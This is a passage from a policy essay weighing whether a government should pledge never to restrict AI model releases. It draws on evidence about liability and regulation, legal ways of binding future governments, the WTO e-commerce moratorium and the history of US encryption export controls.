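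Higher liability does not usually have this effect. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier large studies, one of them their own, which found that higher liability on average went with more research spending and more patents. Firms facing lawsuits have a reason to invent safer products.

Their later work on devices also gives a milder picture. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2024) summarises their study of 37 large groups of lawsuits against 16 firms. The firms' new product introductions in the affected categories fell by about 40 percent while the litigation lasted, typically seven years, and then recovered. Their patenting did not slow. Galasso and Luo add in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that the lawsuits seem to have led firms to develop safer devices.

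Evidence on rules that apply before a product goes on sale is more relevant to a pledge. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes, with the strictest requirements for Class III. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied what happened when the agency moved types of device into a lower class. After a move from Class III to Class II, patenting rose sharply, and the new patents drew more citations and had higher market value. The largest increases came from smaller firms with less experience of regulation. A move from Class II to Class I, the least regulated class, brought only a modest rise.

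This result is useful to someone who wants more investment in AI, though devices and AI models are very different products. A government would probably get most of the gain by avoiding a heavy approval system. Promising to avoid every light requirement as well, such as a short test before release, might add little.

### The expectation that regulators will get it wrong

Supporters of a pledge also expect officials to use the option badly. Officials get blamed for harmful products they allow but rarely hear from the people a blocked product would have helped, many of whom never learn that it existed. This gives officials a personal reason to be too cautious, which is the argument for assuming a high chance of mistaken restrictions in the formula for the option's value.

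*Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, extends this criticism from the FDA to the whole of government. It quotes Adam Thierer, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, who argues that strict precaution would have led governments to ban planes, trains and automobiles from the start. That may be true, but governments had the power to ban all three and let them develop anyway. So although the example is good evidence against strict precaution, it is rather poor evidence that officials with the power to restrict will always use it.

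Nuclear power is a better example for the supporters. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) reports that researchers in the 1950s were working on dozens of types of reactor. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules favoured the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the world, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising type for efficiency or safety. The regulators had made their judgment on early evidence, and engineers are only now, sixty years later, returning to some of the alternatives, such as molten salt reactors.

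Bryan and Teodoridis find the same weakness in early AI laws. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in 2021, ran to more than 100 pages but never used the words "large language model". A regulator trying to prevent harm might also block work that would reduce it. Limits on the size of models, for instance, could stop researchers from building larger ones that turn out to be easier to understand and control.

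They conclude that governments should generally rely on liability after the event instead of bans, and restrict developers in advance only for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. They also want rules that are easy to change, because people writing rules today are unlikely to foresee AI in 2037. This also counts against a permanent pledge, which would be a rule written today for the AI of 2037 and designed to be hard to change.

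Thierer (2016) makes the fullest case for leaving innovators alone in *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that governments should let people use the new technologies they create without official approval by default, and that anyone who wants to stop an experiment should have to prove that it would do serious harm. In his view, societies learn by trial and error, and people have usually adapted to new technologies better than critics expected. He concludes that a government that plans around every worst case will miss the best outcomes, leaving people with fewer services, higher prices and slower growth.

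He also argues that innovators can now move to wherever the rules suit them, which he calls global innovation arbitrage. A country that promised never to restrict AI releases could hope to attract developers from countries that had made no such promise, especially if it was the first to do so. The advantage would shrink as other countries made the same promise.

Thierer does not support an absolute pledge. He writes that permissionless innovation "is not an absolutist position", and notes that governments restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas. He accepts precaution where a harm would be tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A model that helped someone make a pandemic virus could meet most of these conditions once its weights were public, though it is debatable whether the harm would be immediate.

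A table in the book sets a stricter test, under which the harm should also be "highly probable". This matters for AI because few people would accept a 5 percent chance of a pandemic in return for a slightly better model, even though the pandemic would not be highly probable. Thierer also asks for a cost-benefit analysis in each case, which could justify restricting a release because of an unlikely but very large danger.

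Thierer wants a default that officials can overturn with evidence. An absolute pledge would take away their power to do so. Developers would gain some certainty, but the public would lose protection in the few cases that he himself treats as exceptions.

### What the industry asked for in July 2026

In the summer of 2026, the companies with the most to gain from open-weight models had a good opportunity to ask for a permanent promise. A Chinese developer had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and some US officials reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

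The first 25 companies and groups to sign included Meta, IBM, Palantir, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Linux Foundation (Constantin 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed models, joined over the following weekend, and by 3 August more than 270 had signed. Anthropic was the only leading American developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

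The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own model or depending on one supplier. They also say outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in models they can inspect. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would stifle competition or drive innovation abroad. They also want it to leave room for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

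They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot recall the weights. They say the government should not respond by prohibiting open weights. They favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and do not ask for a permanent ban on restrictions.

What counts as a demonstrated harm is unclear. If a convincing laboratory test is enough, the signatories and the supporters of testing hold fairly similar positions. If somebody has to be hurt first, the government would act only after copies of the model had spread.

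The letter is weak evidence for a pledge. It shows that a large part of the industry fears early restrictions, but no signatory says how much more it would invest if the government promised never to impose any. Many signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run models on their own machines. The support of OpenAI and Google is perhaps stronger evidence, because restrictions on open weights would have hurt their competitors.

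GitHub, a platform for sharing software code, made a narrower argument to the NTIA. Its *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* says that current evidence does not support restrictions on sharing models, and that governments should regulate high-risk systems and uses instead. This approach would protect the developer who publishes a model and still regulate the hospital or bank that uses it, but it offers little protection against someone who secretly uses the model to commit a crime.

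In the reply that Anthropic published, Amodei agreed with much of the July letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and strengthen competition. He also welcomed industry proposals for compulsory testing that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Under such a law, most of the businesses that signed the letter would probably never have to submit a model. Keeping the option would mainly burden a few very large developers, which are also best able to bear it. Smaller firms would still be affected if those developers stopped publishing their strongest models.

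### Does the value of waiting support a pledge?

Opponents of AI legislation sometimes use the economics of waiting, which normally supports keeping an option open. Rinehart (2025) does so in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Despite the common complaint that technology moves faster than law, he argues that governments should often leave this gap alone, because regulators, like investors, have a real option and can "hold their authority in reserve" until they know more.

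Rinehart thinks the government can wait because it already has many tools. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and mentions consumer protection law and the power to recall products. For existential risks, he considers detection more important than prevention.

This is a sound but limited argument against passing a hasty bill. A bill written in 2025 would have rested on weaker evidence than one written today. The argument is strongest where a rule would be hard to repeal, as the nuclear example suggests.

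The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to a permanent pledge. A government that makes one also decides early, on the same weak evidence, and deliberately makes its decision hard to reverse. It could instead hold off on both restrictions and a pledge for now. The pledge would also take away some of the tools that make Rinehart comfortable with waiting. A recall is a restriction on release, and detecting a dangerous model is much less useful to a government that has promised not to restrict its release.

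Rinehart admits that companies see the regulator's option as regulatory uncertainty. A supporter of the pledge can reasonably argue that if this uncertainty deters enough investment in the country, the government should stop waiting and commit itself.

But Rinehart's own example shows that a government can commit itself without promising to stay out. He attributes Meta's support for a federal law on children's apps partly to its wish for less legal risk, since one federal law is easier to deal with than many state laws and court cases. On this account, a company may prefer a clear restriction to having no restriction but not knowing whether one will come. An investor in an open-weight model could plan around a known test with a fixed deadline, and might trust it more than a promise never to restrict releases, which the government would be under heavy pressure to break when the next dangerous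 model appeared.

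## Can a government bind its successors?

A pledge never to restrict AI releases will attract investment only if people expect it to outlast the government that made it. That depends on who has the power to undo it, how quickly they can act, and what they would lose by doing so. A president can withdraw a policy in an afternoon, while amending a constitution usually takes years.

### Speeches and executive policies

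A politician can drop a promise made in a speech at any time, and the only penalty is lost votes. George H. W. Bush promised "no new taxes" at the Republican convention in August 1988. Two years later he agreed to a budget that raised the top income tax rate, and his opponents quoted the promise against him until he lost the 1992 election. His defeat came too late to help anyone who had planned around the promise.

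Successors face even less blame for breaking a pledge, since they never made it. In 1984 the Reagan administration stopped giving family-planning aid to foreign groups that perform or promote abortion. Bill Clinton dropped the policy within days of taking office in 1993, George W. Bush restored it just as quickly in 2001, and each change of party in the White House since has reversed it. A later president could just as easily drop the exemption for open-weight models in the August 2026 guidelines.

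Courts sometimes slow a policy reversal. In 2020 the US Supreme Court stopped the Trump administration from ending DACA, a programme that shields people brought to the country illegally as children from deportation, partly because officials had not considered how many people had built their lives around it. But the Court faulted only how officials had reached the decision, so a more careful explanation might have been enough to let them end the programme.

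### Why a legislature cannot bind the next one

A statute is harder to undo because legislators have to pass another one. But in the United States and Britain, an ordinary law cannot stop a later legislature from repealing it, even if its text forbids repeal. Where two statutes conflict, courts generally apply the later one. The usual justification is that voters elect a legislature to govern now, and it could do little if earlier legislatures had made their laws impossible to repeal.

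In 1890 Congress "perpetually dedicated" the land for Rock Creek Park in Washington to public use, and the government charged neighbouring landowners for the benefit. When a later Congress approved a fire station inside the park, some of those landowners sued. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), because the earlier Congress had no power to restrict later ones. For the same reason, a statute promising never to restrict AI releases would not protect a developer if a later Congress decided to restrict them.

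Repeal still takes effort. In the United States, a repeal bill must pass both houses, usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and requires either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. A pledge could therefore survive long after most legislators had turned against it. A British government with a solid majority can repeal a law in weeks, so the same pledge would be weaker there.

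### Eight years that became twenty-three

A law with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win another vote to keep it. Congress used one in 2004, when private companies were about to start flying paying passengers into space. For eight years, with a few exceptions, it barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing rules to protect the people on board. Congress wanted to wait until enough flights had taken place to show which rules were needed, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*.

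The flights came later than expected, and Congress repeatedly extended the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) lists extensions to 2015, to 2023 and then, a few months at a time, to May 2024. Congress extended it twice more that year, and it now runs until January 2028.

By 2023 the FAA wanted the limit to end, and so did RAND, a research organisation the FAA had hired on Congress's orders to study the question. RAND found no sign that the limit itself had helped the industry develop voluntary safety standards. But every company flying people from the United States wanted to keep the limit. An industry advisory committee said the time for rules would come only when flights were routine, which "could take decades". Congress sided with the companies and, in its latest extension, did not ask for further reports on whether the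 industry was ready.

The limit has an exception that lets the FAA propose rules after a flight kills or seriously injures someone on board, or comes close to doing so. The only event so far to meet this condition was a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo that killed a crew member. The FAA issued no new rules, and the crash investigators did not recommend any. A similar exception in a pledge on AI releases would take effect too late to help with weights that had already been published.

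Waiting to regulate is also much easier to justify for spaceflight. The limit on FAA rules covers only the safety of people on board, and companies must tell passengers in writing about the risks. The FAA kept its power to protect everyone else. A pledge on AI releases would mostly endanger people who had not agreed to the risk.

Safety rules won't take effect as soon as the limit ends, either. In 2023 the FAA expected to need about five years to produce a final rule. A government that let an AI pledge lapse would have the same problem unless it had prepared its rules in advance.

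### From three years to permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act began in 1998 as a three-year ban on new state and local taxes on internet access, and on taxes that single out online sales. Congress extended it eight times, once for eleven days, and made it permanent in February 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*.

The last five extensions were part of spending bills needed to keep the government running. The permanent ban was part of a trade enforcement bill, which the Senate passed by 75 to 20, according to The Tax Adviser's *Congress Enacts Permanent Ban on State and Local Internet Taxes* (2016). The latest extension of the spaceflight limit was part of the annual defence bill. This weakens the case for sunset clauses as a safeguard. An expiry date is supposed to make legislators review the evidence, but in these cases they mostly renewed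 the ban as a small part of a much larger bill.

The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the ban could cost states and localities as much as $6.5 billion a year, if all of them would otherwise have charged their usual sales tax. Seven states that taxed internet access before the ban were still doing so in 2016, under an exemption that ended in 2020. Together they collected $563 million a year.

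Congress did not bear this cost, because it was restraining the states, which cannot repeal a federal law. Congress can lift the ban whenever it likes. Proposals to override state AI laws have the same structure.

Courts have also read the ban narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021) describes a case over Chicago's 9 percent amusement tax, which the city had extended to streaming services. Subscribers argued that this discriminated against online entertainment, since the city taxed jukeboxes and pinball machines differently. In 2019 an Illinois appeals court allowed the tax because people mostly stream at home and use jukeboxes in public. Under a pledge on AI releases, courts would have to decide whether a fee, a reporting duty or a liability rule counts as a restriction, and developers could not be sure how they would rule.

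### Why repealable laws last

Neither of these laws was entrenched, that is, made harder to change than ordinary legislation, so Congress could have repealed either one at any time. Both lasted, probably in part because they created groups that would lose from repeal.

Companies make plans around a rule, and changing those plans costs money. When someone proposes ending the rule, it is clear which firms would lose, but the benefits would be spread so thinly that most people would hardly notice them. The firms therefore hire lobbyists, while the public does not. Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, has gained defenders in a similar way.

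A pledge on AI releases would probably gain many more defenders than the spaceflight limit has. Hospitals, universities and software firms that had built their systems on open-weight models would want to keep it, and so would the companies that sell them chips. A repealable pledge can therefore still have value, because within ten years repeal might be politically very difficult. A government can also entrench a pledge this way by accident.

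But the effect takes time to develop. A pledge made in 2027 would be easiest to repeal in 2028, when nobody yet relied on it much and investors most needed reassurance.

### A promise to pay

A government can also put its promise in a contract, and a court can then make it pay damages for breaking the promise. In the 1980s many American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans, were failing. The federal insurer could not afford to repay all their depositors, so regulators encouraged healthier institutions to take over the failing ones. In 1981 Glendale Federal took over a Florida association whose debts exceeded its assets by about $734 million. Regulators agreed to let Glendale count this gap as capital and write it off over 40 years.

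In 1989 Congress tightened the rules and largely ended this treatment. Institutions that had kept their agreements now had too little capital to meet the new requirements, and regulators seized some of them. Glendale and two others sued, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

Justice David Souter's leading opinion reconciled this with the rule that one Congress cannot bind the next. On his reading, the government had promised to bear the loss if the law changed, not to leave the law alone. Congress was therefore free to pass the 1989 law, but the government had to pay for the resulting losses.

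In the earlier developer example, the company had to trust the government to pay the promised compensation. With a signed contract, it could sue for the money, and officials could still block a dangerous model on the day they learned about it.

A firm that sued the government for breaking a contract might wait a long time for damages. A court first awarded Glendale more than $900 million, but in 2004, fifteen years after the law changed, an appeals court upheld a final award of about $381 million. A contract also protects only the firms that sign it, so a start-up that builds on someone else's published model would have no claim.

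A lab that spends billions on training a model would want a promise of billions in compensation if the government blocked its release. Officials facing that bill would probably want very strong evidence before blocking the release. Their caution would be useful if the model were harmless, but they might wait too long if it were dangerous.

### Montana's harder test

Legislators can instead keep the power to restrict but make it harder to use. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a "right to compute" law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) covers government actions that limit people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes in ways that infringe their rights to property and free expression. Such actions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly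 tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

This is close to what American lawyers call strict scrutiny, the test that courts apply to laws restricting speech because of its content. Most laws fail it. Under this test the state has to show that it needs the regulation, whereas ordinarily the challenger has to show that the regulation is unreasonable.

Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines government actions to include any "test" or "permit" that restricts the normal use of computing resources, so a compulsory safety test might itself have to pass strict scrutiny. A compelling interest must be of the highest order, and the state must have no less restrictive way to protect it. Examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud and protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes.

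Weapons are not on the list, but the list is open-ended, and a court would surely accept that preventing a pandemic is a compelling interest. The state would have more trouble showing that a restriction was "demonstrably necessary". Officials who thought a model had a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, as in the base case of the formula, might be right to delay it but unable to prove in court that the delay was necessary.

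The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is much narrower than a national pledge. It applies only to state and local government and does not override federal law. It protects owning and using computing resources but does not mention publishing a model, so it may not cover releases. An earlier version of the bill seems to have required "shutdown capabilities" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure. The final version requires only that operators write a risk management policy after they start using the system.

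A later Montana legislature could repeal the Act with an ordinary vote, though it might have to wait, since it meets only briefly every two years. The legislators tried to give the Act a firmer basis by declaring that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression already include a right to use computing tools. Montana's courts do not have to accept that reading, but if they did, repeal would achieve little, because the constitution itself would protect the right.

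Few other states seem to have followed. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, offers a version of the Act. It likes that the test moves the burden of proof from the citizen to the government. NetChoice, a technology trade association, testified in favour of New Hampshire's version in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). That bill ended in "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Gizmodo's *Right-to-compute laws are spreading across the US as electricity bills skyrocket* reported that lawmakers were considering similar bills in Ohio and South Dakota, and that Idaho's never got past committee.

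### Promises to other countries

A treaty is in principle stronger than a statute because it can give other governments a say in whether a country keeps its promise. Its actual strength depends on what those governments can do about a breach, and the World Trade Organization's (WTO) promise on electronic trade gave them very little power to respond.

In May 1998 the members of the WTO promised to go on charging no customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) describes two weaknesses in this promise. Ministers had to renew it by consensus about every two years, and it was soft law, meaning that it carried political weight but no member could bring a WTO case against another for breaking it. Members can enforce the WTO's main agreements. In 2006, for example, a panel ruled against the European Union's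 delays in approving genetically modified crops.

The promise lapsed after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, and members restored it each time. No member ever charged the duties, though Jose thinks the difficulty of collecting them was probably a bigger reason than the promise.

The promise became more controversial as trade moved online. In 1998 it cost governments almost nothing, because few products were traded digitally. By 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others, worried about losing tariff revenue and control over their own policies, were threatening to block renewal. Ministers then agreed on an end date, and in 2024 they set a final one of 31 March 2026 or the next conference, whichever came first. A pledge on AI releases might develop in the same way, since governments give up little by making it while models are weak, and it would come under the most pressure once models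 were strong.

That conference took place in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States had first asked for a permanent promise and then for one lasting until the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. The chair said "we ran out of time", according to Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026), and the promise expired after 28 years. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that another meeting in October ended without a decision on it.

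The International Chamber of Commerce's page *WTO e-commerce Moratorium* notes that 236 business organisations asked ministers at the conference to renew the promise, but a couple of members could end it just by refusing to agree. The spaceflight companies won their extension from Congress with far fewer allies, because they needed only a majority and could attach it to a bill that was going to pass anyway. A sunset clause is therefore a much stronger safeguard if renewal needs broad agreement.

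The lapse has changed little so far. The law firm Hogan Lovells expected little effect at first, because many countries have made the same promise in other agreements and setting up a system to collect duties takes time. Twenty-three members also said they would charge each other no duties from 8 May 2026, and 67 agreed on interim arrangements for a separate agreement on electronic commerce that is meant to ban the duties permanently. That agreement's place in the WTO is still in dispute. In October the United States criticised the WTO's head for accepting its deposit, and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

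A group of willing countries could make a pledge on AI releases in the same way, but they would probably enforce it weakly, at least in the cases that matter most. If one of them blocked a model that could help someone make a virus, the others would have little reason to complain and might be relieved.

A treaty that companies can enforce themselves binds future governments more tightly. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a country leaves, and investors can take the country to arbitration during that time. A pledge in this form would be very credible, but a government that regretted it would risk large claims for two decades. Only a constitutional guarantee would be harder to undo. The United States added the prohibition of alcohol to its constitution in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. That was quick for a constitutional reversal, but a similar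 delay would be far too long for a government that needed to restrict an AI model.

### What a breakable pledge does to the arithmetic

The formula for the value of the option assumed that the government would keep its pledge. In fact every pledge has some chance of breaking. Let k be the chance that the pledge holds when officials see a warning and want to restrict a class of models. The pledge then prevents only a share k of the useful restrictions, and the same share of the mistaken ones. If investors judge k correctly and invest in proportion to their confidence, the pledge also brings in only k·G. The value of keeping the option minus the value of the pledge becomes:

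> k·p·q·e·H − k·(1 − p)·m·L − k·G

The new result is k times the old one. If the pledge holds one time in four, the result shrinks from +0.15 to about +0.04 in the base case, from +5.30 to about +1.33 when p is 0.10, and from −2.35 to about −0.59 when e is 0.25. A weak pledge makes the decision less important, but it does not change which choice is better.

Supporters therefore give up part of their own case when they reassure critics that a future government would break the pledge in an emergency. Critics do the same when they call the pledge worthless because a later government could repeal it.

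The result can change sign if the government breaks the pledge more readily in some cases than others, or if investors misjudge how likely it is to hold. The table uses the base-case figures (5 for harm prevented, 2.85 for mistaken restrictions and 2 for investment). In the first four rows, investors' confidence equals the average chance that the pledge holds across all warnings. About 92 percent of those warnings concern harmless models.

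| Case | Holds for dangerous models | Holds for harmless models | Investors' confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government always keeps the pledge | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.15 |
| Government usually breaks it, whatever the model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.04 |
| Government breaks it mostly for real dangers | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.84 | −3.25 |
| Government breaks it mostly over false alarms | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.26 | +3.42 |
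| Government keeps it, but investors doubt it | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +1.65 |
| Government usually breaks it, but investors trust it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | −1.46 |

The pledge works best when the government breaks it mostly for real dangers, which is the best argument for making it hard, but not impossible, to break. If officials have to pay damages or win a difficult vote to break the pledge, they will not do so over a weak warning. This prevents many mistakes, but only if officials can get strong evidence about a model in time to use it.

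The opposite pattern may well be more likely for an ordinary statute. A deepfake scandal is visible and angers voters, but a laboratory result showing that a model can help make a virus may interest only specialists. Repeal also usually takes months, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months in some dangerous skills, so the dangerous weights could already be public by the time legislators repealed the pledge. The new restrictions would then fall mainly on later models, many of them harmless.

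A government can also gain by making a promise that investors believe and then breaking it, but probably only once, because its next promise would attract less investment. The formula leaves out the money that investors lose. A country with a poor record of keeping its word is especially at risk of the reverse, which is keeping a pledge that investors doubt. It might write "never" into its constitution to convince them, and give up the whole option to restrict releases in return for a fraction of the investment.

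### Rating the means of commitment

The ratings below apply to a pledge that covers open-weight models. A means of binding successors is credible if investors would probably rely on it, reversible if the government could get out of it before a dangerous model's weights spread, and dangerous if it would probably stop the government from acting in time. The ratings are judgments based on a few cases, most of which have little to do with AI. Contracts rate best because a government can break one immediately and the firm still gets its money, although having to pay very large compensation would make them less reversible in practice.

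| Means | Who can undo it, and how fast | What undoing it costs | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or executive policy | The leader or a successor, in a day | Some votes, or nothing | Reversible, barely credible |
| Statute with an end date | The legislature, in months, or by letting it lapse | A fight with the industry | Credible for a few years, dangerous until it lapses |
| Permanent statute | The legislature, in months or years | Losses for the firms that rely on it | Credible once firms depend on it, and then dangerous |
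| Contract | The government, immediately | Damages, often years later | Credible and reversible |
| Heightened legal test | The legislature, when it next meets; a court can also allow a single restriction | Proof that the restriction is necessary | Fairly credible, dangerous where evidence is thin |
| International declaration without enforcement | Any member, by ignoring it or refusing to renew it | Diplomatic friction | Reversible, barely credible |
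| Treaty that investors can enforce | The government, after notice, with claims possible for years afterwards | Damages, and disputes with other members | Credible and dangerous |
| Constitutional guarantee | Usually large majorities, over years | A long national campaign | Credible and the most dangerous |

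## What happened when the United States relaxed its controls on encryption?

In January 2000 the United States lifted most of its limits on exporting strong encryption software and hardware, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It used an ordinary agency rule, one of the weakest ways to bind a later administration, yet the change has lasted almost 27 years. Opponents of limits on open-weight models often cite this history because officials had given grave warnings about encryption, which online shopping and banking now depend on.

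### Why the government treated encryption as a weapon

Reading enemy messages had helped the Allies win the Second World War, and the National Security Agency (NSA) went on reading foreign messages afterwards. The government therefore put encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and fighter jets. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home but needed a State Department licence to export it. A department official, whose statement appears in the Ninth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), defended the controls by arguing that the spread of encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide information from American intelligence.

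The strength of encryption depends largely on key length, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

From 1992, software companies could get quick permission to export mass-market programs if the encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, showed how little protection this gave by breaking the encryption on a message from the export version of Netscape, then the leading web browser. He tried one key after another on about 120 workstations and two larger computers, and found the right one in eight days. The NSA could presumably have done it much faster.

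To comply with the export limit, Netscape made a 128-bit browser for Americans and a 40-bit one for everyone else. Lotus sold foreign customers a version of its Notes software with 64-bit keys but gave the NSA access to 24 bits of each key, so the agency had to break only 40 bits while other attackers faced all 64.

Export limits did not cover encryption used inside the United States. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. The NSA designed the chip's encryption method, which used 80-bit keys, and kept it secret. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and give their halves to investigators who had legal authority for a wiretap.

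Nobody had to use the Clipper chip, and few people wanted to. Foreign buyers had little reason to choose a telephone whose encryption keys the American government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while sending false versions of the data that investigators needed to identify the key. The administration gave up on the chip within a few years. Blaze's method bypassed a control built into the product, and users of open-weight models can likewise remove the developer's safeguards.

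### From PGP to the January 2000 rule

In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) free to the public. Its encryption was far stronger than the export limit allowed, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years as a possible arms exporter, and prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

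The controls did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program without breaking American law. By then the government could delay foreign sales by American companies, but it could no longer stop people from getting strong encryption.

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with possible military uses. In the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), he cited encryption's growing use to protect privacy and its importance to the economy. But he made the decision only "at this time" and told the departments to put encryption back on the Munitions List, where the law allowed, if a future export statute did not permit adequate controls.

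Even after the transfer, posting encryption code online still counted as an export unless the person posting it took precautions to keep it from leaving the country. Clinton's companion order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), freed officials from having to consider whether foreign companies already sold comparable products. It reserved his right to add further conditions and gave exporters no right to challenge decisions in court. It also encouraged "key recovery", the idea behind Clipper, in which someone keeps a spare key that investigators can obtain.

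Companies that promised to work on key recovery could export 56-bit products for two years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. By 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. The White House announced a new policy that September, before Congress could pass the bill.

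The new policy took effect on 14 January 2000 with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). After one government review of a product, a company could export encryption of any key length to any business or individual abroad, except in a few barred countries. It could also sell retail products, such as operating systems, to foreign governments. Programmers who published source code without charging royalties needed no review, but they had to email the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time they posted it.

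The rule barred programmers from knowingly sending code to seven countries, but anyone there could download it from a public website. The bureau sensibly decided in the last provision that posting code online did not by itself count as knowingly exporting it to those countries. The same problem arises with model weights.

### What the government kept

The government kept some controls on encryption and did not promise to stop regulating it. It still reviewed commercial products before sale, but a company could start selling to non-government customers 30 days after submitting a complete request unless the bureau objected. The government also kept some reporting duties and required a licence to sell specialised products to foreign governments. Sales to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained banned.

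The government loosened the rules further in October 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* dropped the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, and ended the separate treatment of government customers there. In 2021 the Commerce Department ended the notice requirement for most published encryption code, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2021). Programmers must still notify the government if their code uses methods that no recognised standards body has adopted.

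The bureau, now the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), still has its licensing power. Under BIS's *Encryption items*, as it stood in 2025, an exporter needs a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies, and exceptions cover most products. Sales of network penetration tools to many foreign governments are among the exports that need a licence, according to BIS's *When a license is required*. Published source code is now outside the export rules altogether once the programmer has given any notice required.

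| What an American wants to export | 1995 | After January 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code posted online | Licence | No licence, but notice to the government | No licence; notice only for non-standard methods |
| Retail products | Quick approval up to 40 bits, otherwise a licence | Any key length after one review | Any key length, often after the maker classifies the product itself |
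| Specialised products for foreign governments | Licence | Licence | Licence for some products, outside a list of favoured countries |
| Commercial products for embargoed countries | Barred | Barred for seven countries | Barred for a shorter list |

The government could have reversed this relaxation very quickly. The bureau put the January 2000 rule into force on the day it was published, without the usual advance notice, because export controls count as a military and foreign affairs function. It could have tightened the rules in the same way. The statute behind the controls had expired in 1994, and presidents kept the rules in force by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year. Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018, so the legal power to restrict encryption is now, if anything, more secure than it was in 2000.

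The relaxation probably lasted because reversing it would have achieved little and hurt many people. Banks, shops and software companies soon relied on strong encryption, and foreigners could get it without American help. Investors had no promise to rely on, but they could see that a later government would have little reason to tighten the controls again. This counts against the argument that only a pledge can attract investment, though nobody knows how much more companies would have invested with one.

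### Lost sales, weak ciphers and lost intelligence

Estimates of the sales American companies lost vary widely. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council put the loss at a few hundred million dollars a year at least, while an industry group warned that it might reach $60 billion by 2000. The industry's figure depended on a forecast of how fast the market would grow and how many foreign customers would refuse weaker products. The committee's estimate is the safer guide, and it was small even compared with the value of the software industry at the time.

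The controls also discouraged public criticism. The judges in *Bernstein* cited evidence in the committee's report that vendors avoided it because they depended on the officials who granted licences. AI developers that needed government permission to release a model would have the same reason to keep quiet.

The export limits did their most lasting technical damage by leaving weak encryption in software. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two agree on an encryption method. Programmers in the 1990s included weak methods for foreign users to comply with the limits, and much software still supported them in 2015, fifteen years after export rules stopped requiring them.

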